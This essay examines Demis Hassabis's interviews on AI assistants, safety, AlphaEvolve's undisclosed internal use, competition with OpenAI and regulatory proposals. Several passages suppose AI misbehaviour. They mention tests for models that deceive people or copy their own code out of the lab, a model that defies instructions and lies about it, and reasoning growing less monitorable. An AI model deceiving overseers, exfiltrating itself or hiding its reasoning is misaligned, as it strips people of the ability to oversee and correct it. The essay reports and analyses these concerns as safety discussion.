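In 2024, Hassabis said that the field needed to demonstrate uses of AI that clearly benefited people, to change the minds of those who disliked it. Fifteen months later, the hosts reminded him of this and said they thought more people were actively hostile, possibly because they kept hearing from the big laboratories that AI would eventually replace their jobs. The hosts asked whether there had been enough good uses to shift opinion.

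"They take time to develop," Hassabis said. His example was a universal assistant, a product that did not yet fully exist, which would know its user well and work on the user's behalf. Earlier in the interview he had said that it would take over dull tasks and recommend things its user might not have thought to try. It could also protect the user's attention. He argued that someone who wants a single piece of information from social media has to wade through everything else there, which affects their mood and concentration. An assistant could bring back only the useful part.

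The hosts liked this idea, but one of them wasn't sure how Google's advertising team would feel about it. He then moved on to jobs, so Hassabis didn't have to answer. The problem is serious because Google makes much of its money by showing users advertisements, and an assistant that shields them from distractions would presumably block some of those. Google could charge for the assistant, as it does for its $250-a-month plan, but then the assistant would mainly protect people who can afford it. If Google instead put advertising into the recommendations, users would have trouble telling whether a suggestion served them or an advertiser.

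Hassabis was more cautious about AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. The hosts worried that a chatbot that constantly flatters its user could lead to "dark and weird places". Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had not entered this market because it needed to be very careful, and that he preferred to think about a productive assistant. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because an assistant that remembers a person's life and talks with them every day could become a companion even if Google doesn't design it as one.

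Hassabis was also optimistic when the hosts asked about people who might reject AI altogether, as Thoreau turned away from industrial society by moving to Walden Pond. He expected that many people would want to get back to nature, and that radical abundance would give them the time and resources to do it. His answer didn't address people who don't want the technology, because the people he described would be enjoying its benefits.

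Even the useful products Hassabis promised might not win over the people the hosts had in mind, because someone can find an assistant helpful every day and still worry that AI will take their job.

Some of the hostility has since reached elections. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, lists voters' anger in November about data centres as one cause of a sell-off in technology shares. A universal assistant with a billion users would probably need more data centres, so the product Hassabis hopes will improve AI's reputation could also give people another reason to oppose it.

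## Safety and competition with other companies

In February 2024 the hosts spent about four and a half minutes on Hassabis's p(doom), and he declined to give one. According to Mowshowitz's notes, he pointed out that two of the field's best-known researchers disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, was warning that AI could destroy humanity, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea. Hassabis took this as a sign that nobody knew, and said it was nonsense to put a probability on the risk. He was sure only that it was not zero, which he said was reason enough to study it carefully and not wait until the eve of AGI to start. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

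Mowshowitz was "deeply disappointed". He thought Hassabis was perfectly able to compare Hinton's arguments with LeCun's and decide which were stronger, and he doubted that Hassabis was being fully genuine. But he conceded that refusing to give a number might be sensible public relations, given how people react when a prominent person gives one.

Mowshowitz is right about the reasoning, because disagreement between experts is a good reason to give a wide range, which is still an estimate. Hassabis gives a range for AGI, where experts also disagree. In May 2025 he told the hosts that he "obviously" had a probability distribution for when it would arrive, with most of it between five and ten years away. In his defence, he has watched AI progress for decades but has nothing comparable to go on for extinction, which also depends on what companies and governments do. He also said the world should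 prepare even if the risk is small, but he didn't say what he would count as small, and the hosts don't seem to have asked. The size matters to a company deciding whether to train its next model, because a risk worth researching may not be large enough to justify stopping.

The five years Hassabis gave himself to find a better answer end in February 2029. He now expects AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, so he could have that answer at about the same time AGI arrives.

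### The AlphaEvolve disclosure

In the May 2025 interview, one of the hosts described a conversation about AlphaEvolve with an AI safety researcher, whom he did not name. The researcher found the experiments fascinating but disliked that Google had kept AlphaEvolve "sort of hidden for a number of months" while using it on its own systems. The researcher wondered whether, if AI was starting to improve itself, Google would also keep AGI to itself for a while.

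Hassabis replied that AlphaEvolve was "a very nascent self-improvement thing" that still had people involved and produced only small gains. He described a trade-off between testing a system carefully inside the company and getting useful criticism from outside. He said Google also gives some outsiders early access, sometimes including government safety institutes.

One of the hosts pointed out that Google had gone beyond testing AlphaEvolve and was using it to make its data centres and AI training more efficient. Hassabis wanted companies to develop good habits before they had anything like AGI.

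In his second answer, Hassabis said that neither AlphaEvolve nor any other current system was powerful enough to pose an AGI-type risk. He said he didn't know the details of how the project had unfolded, but recalled that for the first few months it was a narrower tool for searching for mathematical functions. He said it was separate from Gemini and still had a long way to go before DeepMind could use it in its "main branch", which was when he thought it would become more serious.

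He did not answer the question about habits. Both replies mainly addressed whether AlphaEvolve was dangerous, though the researcher had not said it was. A direct answer would have said whom DeepMind would tell about a powerful new system and how soon. The second reply also left out the important fact that AlphaEvolve, though not part of Gemini, had already made Gemini's training slightly faster. The phrase "a number of months" was generous to Google, which had been using one of AlphaEvolve's results for over a year.

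The delay is defensible, since companies don't normally announce every tool that makes their computers run faster, and an early announcement would have helped Google's competitors. But openness is easiest when little is at stake, and if Google had enough commercial reason to keep a small improvement private, it will have much more reason to do so with a large one.

Google's written policy came closer to an answer than Hassabis did. In the week of the first *Hard Fork* interview, he told Patel that DeepMind would talk publicly about a safety framework that year, and it published the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets out levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how Google will test for them. The February 2025 version added that Google DeepMind aims to inform government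 authorities if a model reaches one of these levels and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This change addresses much of the researcher's worry, since a model can now require a review before anyone outside Google has it. But Google has not promised to tell the public, and it could still decide not to inform governments because it has stated only an aim to do so.

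### Learning from millions of users

The hosts then observed that they had heard less about safety from AI companies as the models improved, including at the previous day's presentation. They asked whether Hassabis was still as committed to it as he had been three or four years earlier.

"We're just as committed as we've ever been," Hassabis said. DeepMind's founders had planned for success from the beginning, and dealing with the risks was part of the plan. He said the company did robust red teaming before and after a launch, with testers trying to make the model misbehave.

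But he had changed his mind about releasing AI to the public. Five or ten years earlier, he had thought it might be better to keep these systems in the laboratory and work with academics. He now believed that contact with the real world had been useful overall, because a testing team of 100 or 1,000 people can't find everything that tens of millions of users will. Koray Kavukcuoglu, now in charge of Gemini, made the same argument at the Gemini 3 launch. He said nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways", according to Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*.

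The Gemini image scandal is a fair example of what they mean. Users found a fault that Google had missed, and Google withdrew the feature. That was enough because the damage was mostly embarrassment. If a model helped someone make a weapon, switching it off would not undo the harm. Hassabis partly recognised this when he said the industry had been fortunate to learn while its systems were "not that powerful or risky", and that he wanted to know as much as possible ahead of time. His case for learning through release therefore gets weaker as the models improve.

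He thought that would start to matter between mid-2027 and mid-2028, when he expected agents to become really capable. "I think things are going to get very serious in two, three years' time," he said. By then he wanted a step change in research on how to analyse and control AI. He had told Patel this might involve tests of whether a model can deceive people or copy its own code out of the laboratory, sealed environments for experiments, and narrow AI systems that help scientists understand a more general one. Mowshowitz thought these ideas were reasonable but only "a grab bag", with no overall plan for controlling a system smarter than people.

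Patel asked Hassabis what would make him halt the training of the next Gemini. Hassabis suggested that he might do so if the system defied its instructions and lied about it. Ideally, he said, the company would then pause and find out why. Mowshowitz wanted a firmer commitment.

In September 2026 two DeepMind safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, warned that it was getting harder to monitor AI by reading its reasoning. The most advanced reasoning models show part of their reasoning in a form people can follow, which gives outsiders a rare chance to study how they behave. Shah and Dragan criticised OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning they thought was becoming worryingly less transparent. They argued that competition may weaken companies' motivation to fix this and that regulation could help, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reports. They also thought companies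 could still design more capable models that stay transparent. Shah and Dragan work for a competitor of OpenAI, but their concern applies to any company's models, because people have less reason to trust a model's good behaviour in tests if they can't follow how it reaches its answers.

### International norms

In both of the longer interviews, Hassabis argued that no single country could manage these risks. In 2024, according to Shortform's summary of Hard Fork, he was encouraged that leaders at Britain's AI safety summit the previous autumn had recognized a need to coordinate. In May 2025 he said that safety work had "got to be international", because companies in several countries are building a technology that will affect everyone. He wanted countries to agree on what AI should be used for, and companies and academics to agree on shared tests of safety and reliability, which he said did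 not yet exist. On export controls, he doubted that every country should be able to train the most advanced models, but he also wanted the world to adopt Western technology.

The hosts asked whether AI was leading to a conflict between two blocs, with the United States supplying its Gulf allies with chips that China could not use. Hassabis thought AI was getting caught up in larger geopolitical changes. He hoped that more powerful systems would make countries realise "we're all in this together", and that AGI would take longer to arrive so that scientists at least had time to start cooperating. He has since moved his own forecast for AGI earlier.

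### Power, and DeepMind's place inside Google

According to the chapter marks on Hard Fork's video, the second-longest chapter of the first interview, at more than seven minutes, is about whether AI will concentrate power. In Shortform's paraphrase, Hassabis agreed that AI could centralise power and wealth, and that this would be a danger if people did not share in the benefits. The hosts also brought up OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit. The written accounts of the episode do not include his reply, although one viewer was struck by his expression.

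The comparison was awkward for him. A nonprofit board can, in principle, turn down money to keep a dangerous system off the market, but DeepMind belonged to one of the world's largest companies. Its founders had tried to protect it in another way. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google for $650 million, computing power and the right to run it independently. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) reports that he had turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg.

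That independence did not last. DeepMind was known for systems that learn by trial and error, such as the Go program AlphaGo, while OpenAI focused on language models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google needed a competitor quickly, so it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. By May 2025 Hassabis was describing DeepMind to the hosts as "the engine room of Google". The following February he compared it to a "nuclear power plant that's plugged into the rest of this amazing company", according to Fortune (2026). When he stepped down in August, 虎嗅网 expected Google to absorb the laboratory completely.

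The hosts asked what this meant for someone who joins DeepMind to build AGI and is then asked to help shoppers try on clothes. Hassabis said that Google had enough product engineers to let researchers stay in research, and that many researchers liked having billions of people use their work. He addressed staffing but not DeepMind's power within Google, and a division that supplies technology to the rest of a company does not normally set the company's direction. If DeepMind wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons, it would have to disappoint the people in charge of Search, Android and YouTube, and Hassabis did not say who would win.

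### Google against OpenAI

Roose and Newton noticed how much Google's confidence had grown. Two years earlier, it was insecure about ChatGPT and trying to make a success of Bard, its first chatbot. In May 2025, its Gemini app had 400 million monthly users. One of the hosts took that number more seriously than the 1.5 billion people who saw Google's AI summaries each month, because Google puts the summaries at the top of its search results, while people have to seek out Gemini.

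In November 2025, as Gemini 3 was coming out, the hosts asked Hassabis and Woodward about the AI race. According to the summary of that Hard Fork episode, the two described fierce competition and did not claim a definite lead. They talked instead about how fast Google was improving and how many people it could reach. Google can put a new model into Search, Maps, YouTube and Android, which billions of people already use, and learn from how they use it. It had also made Gemini 3 cheap enough to run in Search on the day it launched.

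This is an advantage, but it had not yet made Gemini more popular than ChatGPT. In late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users, according to The Information. The gap is wider than 150 million, because Gemini's monthly total includes people who open the app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss.

Hassabis was wise not to claim the lead. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that week that Google was back at the top of the leaderboards, but that another leading model would be along "in a month or two" (Evans, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI was making the bigger claims. After it released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, agreed. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind's Shane Legg answered that Astra did not seem to meet even OpenAI's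 own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable mental work.

Near the end of that interview, Roose asked whether AI was in a bubble. New Atlas' *'AI industry is in a bubble' warns Google DeepMind co-founder* (2025) quotes Hassabis as answering, "It's too binary a question." He thought parts of the industry probably were, citing new companies that raised tens of billions of dollars "with basically nothing" to show for it. He argued that Google was different because it could earn money right away by improving products people already used. He also saw half a dozen to a dozen possible new businesses for Alphabet, in areas such as robotics and drug discovery, that might each eventually be worth hundreds of billions. He said Google's job was to win whether or not there was a bubble.

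A month later, in ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of an 'AI bubble'*, he called the enthusiasm "almost an overreaction to the underreaction" DeepMind met when it started. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, was less reassuring, telling the BBC in the week of the Gemini 3 launch that no company, "including us", would be immune if a bubble burst.

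Both men can be right, since Google could lose a lot of money in a crash and still lose less than its competitors. But this outcome would worsen the problem the hosts had raised in 2024. If investors stopped funding AI, the companies most likely to survive would be those with large profits from other businesses, so fewer companies would control the technology.

### Calls to slow down

Hassabis has said elsewhere that competition makes safety harder. McDowell reports that at Stanford in 2026, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with them.

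In July he made a detailed proposal for the United States to create a standards body that would examine the most advanced models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if they became too dangerous. He based the idea on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Technical experts would staff the new body. Hassabis regarded the cybersecurity risks of existing models as an early warning and expected later models to bring more serious biological and nuclear dangers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

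This proposal goes well beyond anything he told *Hard Fork*, though it is less international. An American body would be easier to set up than a treaty and could cover Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have no authority over Chinese laboratories. Because the companies would pay for it, it would need strong government backing to stop one of them from releasing a profitable model.

In September Hassabis supported a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to slow the release of advanced models without stopping research. He thought the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, said that the idea was worth considering and that capabilities must not get ahead of safety.

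James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said the only AI race the company wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right, 凤凰网 reports. By then Hassabis no longer ran DeepMind day to day. He wants an outside body to coordinate a slowdown because a company that waits while others carry on may lose customers without making anyone safer. He has not said what Google would do in the meantime.

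Amodei's proposal would also make the question about AlphaEvolve more urgent. If laboratories keep developing models but release them later, they will spend longer using systems that nobody outside knows about. Hassabis's standards body would examine models before their public release, but by then a company could have been using them for months.
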